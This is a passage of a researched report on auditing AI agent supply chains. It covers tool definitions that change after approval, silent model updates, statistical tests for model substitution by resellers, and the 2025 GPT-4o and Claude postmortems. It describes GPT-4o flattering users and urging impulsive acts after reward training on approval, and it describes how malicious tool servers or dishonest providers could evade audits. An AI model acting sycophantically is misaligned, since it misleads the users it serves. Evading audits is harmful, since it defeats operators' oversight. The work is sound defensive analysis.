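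An operator who runs a tool's package on its own machines can hash the code as well as the definition, and stay on the version it reviewed. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the operator has to take the developer's word for what code is running. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *MCPThreatHive* that an MCP server may behave differently after an audit, because the protocol does not require signatures or fixed versions. Even if the protocol required both for tool definitions, the remote code could still change. The MCP maintainers give the example of a server that labels a tool as read-only but deletes files anyway, and they recommend network controls or isolation wherever an operator needs a guarantee.

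As with approved edits to Grok's prompt, a matching hash is no protection if the description was already harmful when the retailer approved it.

### When every update asks for approval

Most changed definitions are harmless. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* describes a routine case in which a developer updates a package from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0 and the monitoring system raises three alerts because the maintainer reworded three tool descriptions. Nobody could distinguish this update from an attack using the hashes alone.

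Suppose the refund agent uses 20 tools and developers reword each tool's description six times a year. Someone at the retailer then receives 120 approval requests a year, and several years might pass without a malicious one. That person may start approving requests without reading them, as NIST warned. Shen and colleagues include this habit, which they call consent fatigue, among their 38 threats, and the MCP maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction. A strict hash check that sends every mismatch to a person could therefore give little more protection than no check, while leaving a record that someone approved each change.

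The operator can reduce the number of approval requests without ignoring any change. The client can accept a new icon automatically, since icons are meant for people. New wording can go through regression tests first, and then a person can review only the changed words and the test results. New tools, wider permissions and looser input limits should always go to a person, and these changes should be rare enough to get proper attention.

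ETDI's request for approval needs a user present to answer it, but the refund agent works unattended. While a change waits for review, the client can keep giving the model the approved description, so the new wording has no effect. This works only while the server still accepts the old inputs. If it doesn't, the agent has to stop issuing refunds until someone reviews the change, and a manager with customers waiting will be tempted to approve it without reading it.

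## Models that change behind a fixed name: hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints

A rented model, like the code behind a remote tool, can change while its name stays the same. Statistical tests can now reveal many such changes for a few dollars a year or less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports about one suspected change per endpoint every 14 months across the 189 endpoints monitored.

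### What a model name promises

OpenAI offers some models under both an alias and a dated name. The alias, such as gpt-realtime-mini, points to whichever version OpenAI chooses. The dated name, such as gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06, always refers to one version, called a snapshot. On 13 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company moved the gpt-realtime-mini alias to a December snapshot and told customers who needed the old version to use its dated name. An agent approved under the alias got a different model that day, although its operator had changed nothing.

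A customer can pin a dated model name only until the provider retires it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized variants. Preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI shut down the October snapshot of gpt-realtime-mini on 23 July 2026, so a customer who pinned it in January had to move within about six months.

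The notice periods cover retirement, but a model can also change while its name stays in service. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimizing its serving software, and said the weights were unchanged. In September it fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encode images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A refund agent that judges photos of damaged goods might have started paying different claims that day. OpenAI's API reference, in a copy hosted by Apidog, recommends that customers use pinned versions and run their own evaluations as the best way to keep a model's output consistent. Customers still have to know when to rerun those evaluations, and not every provider announces its changes.

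### Why identical requests return different numbers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities or logprobs, along with the text. A probability of 0.61 has a logprob of about −0.5. In practice, the logprobs would differ between identical requests even if the model stayed the same, so the retailer could not compare them the way it compares hashes.

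The cause is rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A model's scores come from billions of such operations, so the order of addition affects the result slightly.

Other customers' traffic changes that order. A server processes several requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies this as the main reason that nearly all endpoints give varying answers. The company's researchers asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0,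 where the model always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how token probabilities varied across 50 runs in each setting, on four models and four kinds of processor. A token's probability varied noticeably if it lay between about 0.1 and 0.9, and very little if it was near 0 or 1. Larger batches increased the variation, while the kind of processor made almost no difference. The underlying scores varied about equally for likely and unlikely tokens, so an unlikely token's logprob can fluctuate even when its probability hardly changes.

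Providers could remove much of this noise. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt such software. Even then, exact comparison would work only while the model, the serving software and the processor all stayed fixed, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that real deployments often mix several kinds of each.

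### Comparing averages instead of single answers

When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, each token's logprob fluctuated around a steady average. Their method, logprob tracking, compares such averages. A monitor sends "x", requests a single token of output, and records the logprobs of the likeliest candidates for that token, of which providers return between 5 and 20. It collects N responses in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one response's list, the monitor gives it the lowest logprob in that response, because its true value cannot be higher. The monitor then averages each token's values within each period and computes

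S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second periods, and n is the number of tokens.

Suppose the retailer sends four requests in March and four in April, and tracks two tokens:

| Request | "The", March | "It", March | "The", April | "It", April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.60 | −0.56 | −1.50 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.57 | −0.55 | −1.52 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.63 | −0.57 | −1.48 |
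| 4 | −0.50 | −1.60 | −0.56 | −1.50 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.60 | −0.56 | −1.50 |

An equality check would have reported a change at the second March request. The averages differ by 0.06 for "The" and 0.10 for "It", so S is 0.08.

A permutation test shows whether noise alone could easily produce a difference of 0.08. If the model has not changed, the labels "March" and "April" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often give an S at least as large. There are 70 ways to divide eight requests into two groups of four. Swapping the first request of each month, for example, reduces S to 0.04. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped reach 0.08, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the monitor would report a change. With more requests there are too many divisions to try, so the program draws some at random.

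A single-letter prompt can reveal a change in how a model handles refunds because most modifications alter weights throughout the model, which affects its response to almost any input. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, performed only about one percentage point better than "x".

### Results on 290 altered models

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, and they applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, for 290 versions in all. Some versions were trained further (fine-tuned) on 1 to 512 real conversations. Others had random noise added to their weights, or had between a thousandth and all of their weights set to zero. The researchers mixed the test requests with other traffic to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

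They scored each method by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of real changes detected against the share of false alarms as the alarm threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a comparison between the original model and an altered version gives a higher S than a comparison between two sets of answers from the original. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

Logprob tracking scored 0.915 for overall accuracy, compared with 0.878 for a test that compares accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing, which compares the text of longer answers. The lead over the algebra test is uncertain because the two 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, but logprob tracking is clearly cheaper. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly sampling for a year costs $0.14 with logprob tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing.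 Logprob tracking also detected much smaller changes of some kinds. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the threshold was about 6% for the algebra test and half for model equality testing.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a tolerable number of false alarms. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms from one endpoint. An operator therefore has to set the threshold much higher than a single test would require, which makes small changes harder to detect.

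All three methods had trouble with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to add to them. Each correction is the product of two tables of numbers, one with eight columns and the other with eight rows in these tests, so it can change the model in far fewer independent directions than ordinary fine-tuning can. The best approximation of a full update using k directions has size √(σ₁² + … + σₖ²), where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the sizes of the full update along its separate directions, largest first. The full update is larger because it also includes the remaining terms.

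In the smallest of the five models, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as a single ordinary step. The formula explains why LoRA's updates are smaller, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Both kinds of training used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and developers usually set a higher one for LoRA. Real LoRA changes may therefore be easier to detect than those in TinyChange. The distance the weights move is also a poor guide to the consequences, because a small update could target exactly the behavior an operator cares about.

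### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored the 189 endpoints, run by 10 providers, every hour for more than four months. Endpoints joined and left during the study, so the total monitoring time was 42.8 endpoint-years. Nobody outside the providers knew when the models really changed, so the researchers set a strict rule. They compared each window of 24 samples with the one before it, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The rule would have missed the shift of 0.08 in the retailer's example and many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory.

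Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the endpoints served such models, which explains only part of the imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, about four times the rate. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model still chooses its numerical precision, software and hardware, so a customer cannot tell from the public weights what is running.

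The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no flagged changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. This is good evidence against large, lasting shifts, but the rule for flagging changes was so strict that it could have missed other changes by OpenAI.

The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change, which is why the 37 remain "suspected". At least one change looks trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turns the model's output into text.

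### What an alarm does and does not establish

Logprob tracking raises the same kind of alarm whether a model has new weights, a new hidden system prompt or a new graphics card (GPU) to run on. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate monitor that compares only the text of an endpoint's answers, and a hardware change set off that monitor too. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

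Chauvin and colleagues consider this lack of distinction acceptable, because any systematic change in output can affect customers and providers ought to disclose it. They have a point. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, shows that changing the number or version of GPUs can significantly alter a model's answers, especially when it reasons at length before answering. But an operator who suspended the refund agent after every hardware repair would soon stop trusting the monitor. It makes more sense to rerun the 500 past claims after an alarm, and to suspend the agent only if its decisions have changed. The rerun costs much more than the monitor, which costs cents, so the operator can save it for when there is an alarm.

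A harder limit is that most endpoints don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Providers can also make the requests more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own service. A dishonest provider could recognize the test's prompt, the letter "x", and return stored answers, so an operator who has reason to suspect this should vary the prompt. The test examines only the first token, so it could miss a change that only makes answers shorter.

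### Border inputs, for endpoints that return only text

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without logprobs. They look for border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely first word of the answer. A tie is very easy to upset at low temperature. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

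where zᵢ is its score and T is the temperature. If two tokens tie, each has a probability of 50% at any temperature. Now suppose a small change to the model raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability becomes 50.25%, and nobody would notice the difference without tens of thousands of samples. At a temperature of 0.001 it becomes 99.995%, and a handful of samples is enough. If one token leads clearly, the opposite happens, and lowering the temperature hides small changes because the same token always wins.

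Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding makes them common. To find them, the monitor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts. At every later check, it collects three more answers to each prompt and measures how much the mix of tokens has changed. The method thus relies on the same noise that makes an equality check unreliable. If providers adopted fully deterministic serving, border inputs would probably disappear at temperature 0, but a plain comparison of answers would then work.

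On TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only competitor cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints, which they had chosen partly for their low prices. They also searched an earlier set of 93 endpoints and found 53 to monitor. They checked these once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. They counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days. Under that rule, a refund agent could pay claims on a different model for four days or more before an alarm.

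The provider had documented one of the eight. According to its public changelog, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different, larger model, on 29 January 2026. Customers who still requested the old model by its full name and version received answers from the new one.

Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer. If the provider hides that reasoning, the monitor cannot observe the first token, so border inputs do not work. Two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock service were unusable for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with no logprobs and no way to set the temperature or turn off reasoning, so neither logprob tracking nor border inputs at temperature 0 will work on it.

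The monitor that Leshin and colleagues built needs no such settings. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, converts the answers into lists of numbers, and tests whether their distribution has changed since the last baseline. A border-input check needs only 15 requests, but the operator has to find new border inputs after each change. The fixed prompts work for any model. In controlled trials, the monitor detected a new model, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

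Leshin and colleagues also compared companies that served the same open-weight model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. They detected no changes at Moonshot, which created the model, but nearly every check at another host, DeepInfra, raised an alarm. When an endpoint varies that much, customers can learn almost nothing from another alarm about whether the model has been replaced. They would do better to choose a steadier host before approving an agent on it.

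## A cheaper model sold under another's name: auditing from text alone

Monitoring an endpoint for changes cannot reveal that it ran the wrong model from the first day. It also works poorly on an endpoint that answers most requests with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one, because the mixture may stay the same for months. To catch either, a customer has to compare the endpoint with the model it is supposed to run, usually using only the text the endpoint returns.

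Resellers have a reason to cheat, since they can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that sell unofficial access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, and found 187 research papers that had used them. They tested three of the services closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly when accessed through Google, and about 37% when accessed through each of the three services.

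A provider trying to avoid detection would substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run, sending it 10% of requests cuts the provider's running costs by 8%, and a regression test would probably miss it. Suppose the model approved for the refund agent misjudges 2% of claims and the substitute misjudges 8%. If the unapproved substitute decides a tenth of the claims, the overall error rate is 2.6%, or 13 errors on the retailer's 500 past claims instead of 10. Chance alone often produces a difference that large.

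### Why honest providers differ

Two honest providers can load the same weights and still return noticeably different text. One may use a higher temperature, while the other keeps only the most likely candidates at each step. Some providers apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of words the answer has already used. Some add their own system prompt, and many round the weights to save memory. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *API-TAIL* that providers seldom document these choices. In earlier work, they found that one model's own developer applied a repetition penalty on its platform.

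An audit that compares every provider with a single reference set-up will therefore flag honest companies. A fairer audit tests whether any legitimate configuration of the advertised model could have produced the answers. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis because it includes many possible distributions of text instead of one. Allowing a wide range of configurations protects honest providers but makes a substitute easier to hide, since the auditor has to ignore every difference that a legitimate setting could explain.

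### Earlier tests, and what mixing does to them

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a comparison of two samples. They generated reference answers from the published weights of Meta's Llama models and collected a provider's answers to the same prompts. Their test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they match. It then computes

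D = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the provider's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples)

If both samples come from the same model, D should be close to zero. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected rounded weights and watermarks (hidden statistical marks in the text) with a median power of 77.4%. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. To allow for one kind of legitimate variation, Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision model and a 16-bit copy.

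That allowance is too narrow for endpoints in ordinary use. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 trials on endpoints that were serving the model they claimed to serve. Most trials added a role prompt, such as one for customer support, and either changed the temperature or included retrieved documents. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 29 of the 30.

The test also fails when a provider mixes models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the answers from 70-billion-weight Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. Cruder swaps should be easier to catch, since an 8-bit copy is a very close substitute, but the simpler checks that Cai and colleagues tried had other problems. A provider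 can blame a low benchmark score on an undisclosed temperature, or recognize the benchmark's questions and send only those to the real model. Models asked to identify themselves usually named their family, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision got a reliable answer. Adding one line to the system prompt generally made a model give a false name.

Model equality testing also sends each prompt many times, which a provider could notice. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary prompts once each. For every prompt, they generate 100 answers on their own copy of the model and rank the provider's answer among them by how unlikely its words are. If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking, so answers that cluster at one end across the 100 prompts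 reveal a difference. The test beat model equality testing in most of their comparisons, though neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of two of the three models studied.

The rank-based test was also less sensitive to formatting. One provider dropped the space at the start of each answer, and model equality testing raised an alarm every time until Zhu and colleagues put the space back. But they used the same temperature and other settings on both sides of the comparison, which an outside auditor often cannot do.

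### API-TAIL, step by step

In October 2026, Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies published a test that does not require knowing the provider's settings. It relies on the fact that an unusual temperature or penalty makes all of a provider's replies slightly more or less surprising, while a substitute model that answers a few requests produces a few replies that look very strange.

The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights. It sends, say, 200 different prompts, collects one reply to each, and runs its own copy over the replies to find the probability of every token in them. A token's surprisal is its logprob without the minus sign, so it is 0.36 for a token with a probability of 70% and 2.30 for one with 10%. Some passages are naturally harder to predict than others, so the test compares each surprisal with the average to be expected at that point. The score of a whole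 reply is

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the expected surprisal there, and σₜ² is its variance. Replies that the claimed model wrote itself should mostly score between −2 and 2.

If a model has three options, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, at every token of a 30-token reply, the expected surprisal is 0.80 per token and the variance is 0.49. The model would normally choose the three options about 21, 6 and 3 times. A reply containing them 15, 6 and 9 times would have a total surprisal of 35.7 instead of 24.1, and a score of 3.03.

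Next, the auditor fits one temperature to the whole batch. It recalculates all 200 scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which they add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest provider's settings cause. Then it counts the replies that still score above 3.

To set the alarm threshold, the auditor generates replies beforehand with its own copy of the model, under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, it simulates many honest audits and finds the count that 95% of them do not exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold. In the four main settings that Mei and colleagues tested, it was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

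Suppose the retailer audits a provider that sends 10% of requests to a substitute, and the threshold is 5. Suppose also that 1% of the claimed model's replies score above 3, compared with 30% of the substitute's:

| Source of the replies | Replies | Share scoring above 3 | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed model | 180 | 1% | 1.8 |
| Substitute | 20 | 30% | 6.0 |
| Total | 200 | | 7.8 |

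The audit would catch this provider about 80% of the time, because the count varies by chance. For an honest provider, the expected count would be 2, and fewer than 2% of audits would raise a false alarm. If the substitute wrote more like the claimed model, so that only 10% of its replies scored above 3, the expected count would be 3.8 and the audit would catch the provider about 18% of the time.

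### What API-TAIL caught and missed

Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest endpoints, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B-it, both open-weight models. They used short replies at a fixed temperature and long replies at the provider's default settings. As the main substitute, they chose the previous Qwen release for Qwen and a cheaper sibling for Gemma. These are the results for 200 requests:

| Claimed model | Reply length | Power at 10% substitution | Highest false-alarm rate on any honest endpoint |
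|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 30 tokens | 0.33 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 400 tokens | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Up to 30 tokens | 0.89 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Up to 400 tokens | 1.00 | 6.9% |

When the researchers calibrated the rank-based test and model equality testing on the same range of configurations, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions in the short-reply settings. Model equality testing was at a disadvantage because they had cut it to two answers per prompt to fit the budget. However, a separate run with the usual ten also detected nothing.

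A power of 0.33 means two audits in three miss the substitute. Sending 400 requests instead of 200 raised the power from 0.33 to 0.62, and from 0.69 to 0.93 for long Qwen replies. An audit costs less than $0.16 in provider charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so a larger one is affordable. Substitutes from another model family were much easier to catch, often even at a 5% share.

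Sending more requests did not help in one case. Mei and colleagues also collected replies from the previous Qwen release on its developer's own platform. When they mixed long replies from that source into the batch, the test's power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them going to the old model. The test had caught the same release 69% of the time at a 10% share when another company served it. Mei and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the developer's default settings may suppress the improbable words that the test looks for. An operator therefore cannot treat a pass as evidence that the provider has stopped using the old release.

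All the mixtures were also artificial. The genuine model's outputs in each came from the researchers' own copy rather than a commercial provider, so the statistical power to detect actual substitution by a provider could be higher or lower than in these tests.

The results also depend on which configurations the auditor accepts as legitimate. When the accepted range left out penalties, false alarms on the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. Mei and colleagues included some weights rounded to 4 bits in the range, and Qwen endpoints that served 4-bit weights almost never set off an alarm. A retailer that had approved 16-bit weights might want to detect this rounding, but it would have to exclude 4-bit weights from the range and accept the loss of some honest providers. One Qwen endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and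 99% with long ones. That provider may be honest about the model, but its prompt is part of the agent's configuration, so a retailer that never approved the prompt should welcome the alarm.

API-TAIL needs only one reply per prompt, so the retailer could in principle run it on the refund agent's real conversations. A dishonest provider would then have no test prompts to recognize. The retailer would have to calibrate the threshold on similar conversations, and the provider would have to return all of the model's output, including any reasoning before the answer.

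### Fingerprints that name a family

An auditor can also try to identify the model behind an endpoint, rather than check it against one claimed model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), an early tool for this, sends a small set of questions chosen because different models answer them differently. A trained classifier then uses the replies to pick the closest entry in a library of known models.

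According to Zhu and colleagues, developers of fingerprints generally want them to survive fine-tuning and changes in deployment, so that they can prove where a model came from. An auditor needs a test that reacts to those changes. Related models are also harder to tell apart because their training leads them to produce similar text. Gao and colleagues detected every swap between unrelated models in their tests, but only about 75% of swaps between related Llama models. Cai and colleagues cite earlier classifiers that identified which model wrote a text with about 98% accuracy, and distinguished larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. Their own classifiers, trained to separate original models from 8-bit copies, were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing. For the refund agent, a fingerprint could reveal that a Llama model had replaced a Qwen model, but probably not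 that the provider had rounded the Qwen model's weights or lightly retrained it.

The model names that LLMmap returns may also be wrong. It matched 11 of the 24 endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested to a model other than the one advertised. Two of the 11 matches were to a more expensive model in the same family, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. These look like classification errors, since a cheating reseller would have no reason to supply the more expensive model. At two services, "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet the accuracy of these endpoints on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the real GPT-5. The services may have run a stronger model that was missing from LLMmap's library, since the classifier always has to choose one of the library's entries. This seems more likely than Zhang and colleagues'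 suggestion that a substitute can keep up on standard tasks.

A model can also match its advertised name and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did badly on the medical questions, matched its name at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money. Only the benchmark revealed the problem, so an operator who relies on fingerprints still needs regression tests.

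### When the weights are closed

API-TAIL and the rank-based test both need the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish. An auditor checking a reseller of a closed model can still use the developer's official endpoint as the reference.

Fang and colleagues audit resellers using obscure facts. They have the official model propose questions with numerical answers, ask it each one several times under different prompts and settings, and keep those it always answers the same way. The answers can be wrong, and a repeatable mistake is useful because another model is unlikely to make the same one. They then measure how often the official endpoint's answers differ from the stored ones, add a margin for chance, and flag a reseller whose answers differ significantly more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed on 1.3% of its 224 questions, so a reseller would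 be flagged at about 16 mismatches, or 7%.

The method caught all 155 substitutions by models in the same price tier or a cheaper one, and raised no false alarms in 16 trials on honest endpoints. Sixteen trials could not rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but the method also raised no false alarms in 28 later trials on a larger set of models, or in the 30 trials with changed prompts and temperatures. An audit cost at most $0.67 once the questions existed. Partial substitution was harder to catch. The method detected it 95% of the time only when the substitute handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models, so it would usually miss a substitute that handled 10%.

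In a field test, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at six resellers, and six of the seven were advertised as running Claude models. Seven resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed the test at five of these resellers, and the more expensive version failed at one. A flag shows that the answers differ from the official ones, but does not establish that the reseller swapped the model.

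*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that prompts a model for random digits instead of facts. Each language model favors certain digits and sequences. IRIS learns these biases from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then estimates what share of requests went to a substitute, typically to within about four percentage points. With 80 requests and a 30% share, its average power to detect substitution was 0.85, but that figure covers only 218 of 272 pairs of models. The rest were too hard to tell apart, many because the models were closely related. A provider could also easily recognize a request for random digits and send it to the real model.

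None of this works if the auditor suspects the official endpoint itself, because there is no better copy to compare it with. Gao and colleagues suggest using an earlier sample from the same endpoint as the reference, as logprob tracking does. If the retailer saves the raw text of several answers to each of a few dozen prompts on the day it approves the refund agent, it can apply better tests as they appear. To establish which model the endpoint was running that day, it would need the provider's cooperation, through trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof.

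## Updates that passed their tests: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

An operator needs a behavioral regression test to find out whether a change matters for the agent's work, both when a monitor raises an alarm and when the operator is planning an update. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more staff and data than a retailer, both tested their models and still missed problems that users later noticed.

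### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

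Before the release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who spent time talking to the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

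A few testers were uneasy about the update, but its test results were good. OpenAI released it because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI trained the update with a new reward signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test was a poor guide partly because OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good. The retailer would make the same mistake if it judged a new refund agent by customer satisfaction, which would probably be highest if the agent paid every claim.

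By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see from early use that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good.

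### Three faults in serving Claude

OpenAI had at least meant to change GPT-4o. In August 2025 Anthropic's Claude models got worse although nobody intended to change them. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models:

| Fault | Effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August |
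| Wrong setting on servers with Google's AI processors | Tokens that should be rare became likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September |
| Compiler bug | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5 from late August, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which offered the same model, the error peaked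 at 0.18% of requests. Anthropic's status report *Model output quality* (2025) dates the error from 5 August to 4 September.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because so few requests were affected. Suppose Sonnet 4 failed 10% of tasks on the right servers and 20% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would have risen from 10% to 10.08%, and even in the worst hour to only 11.6%. After one message had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too, so a few customers could get much worse results while the average barely changed.

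Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes also hid the damage. A programming agent that writes a faulty line can read the error message, correct the line and pass the test. If the tester scores only the finished program, that run counts as a success. Counting errors along the way would have been a more sensitive test.

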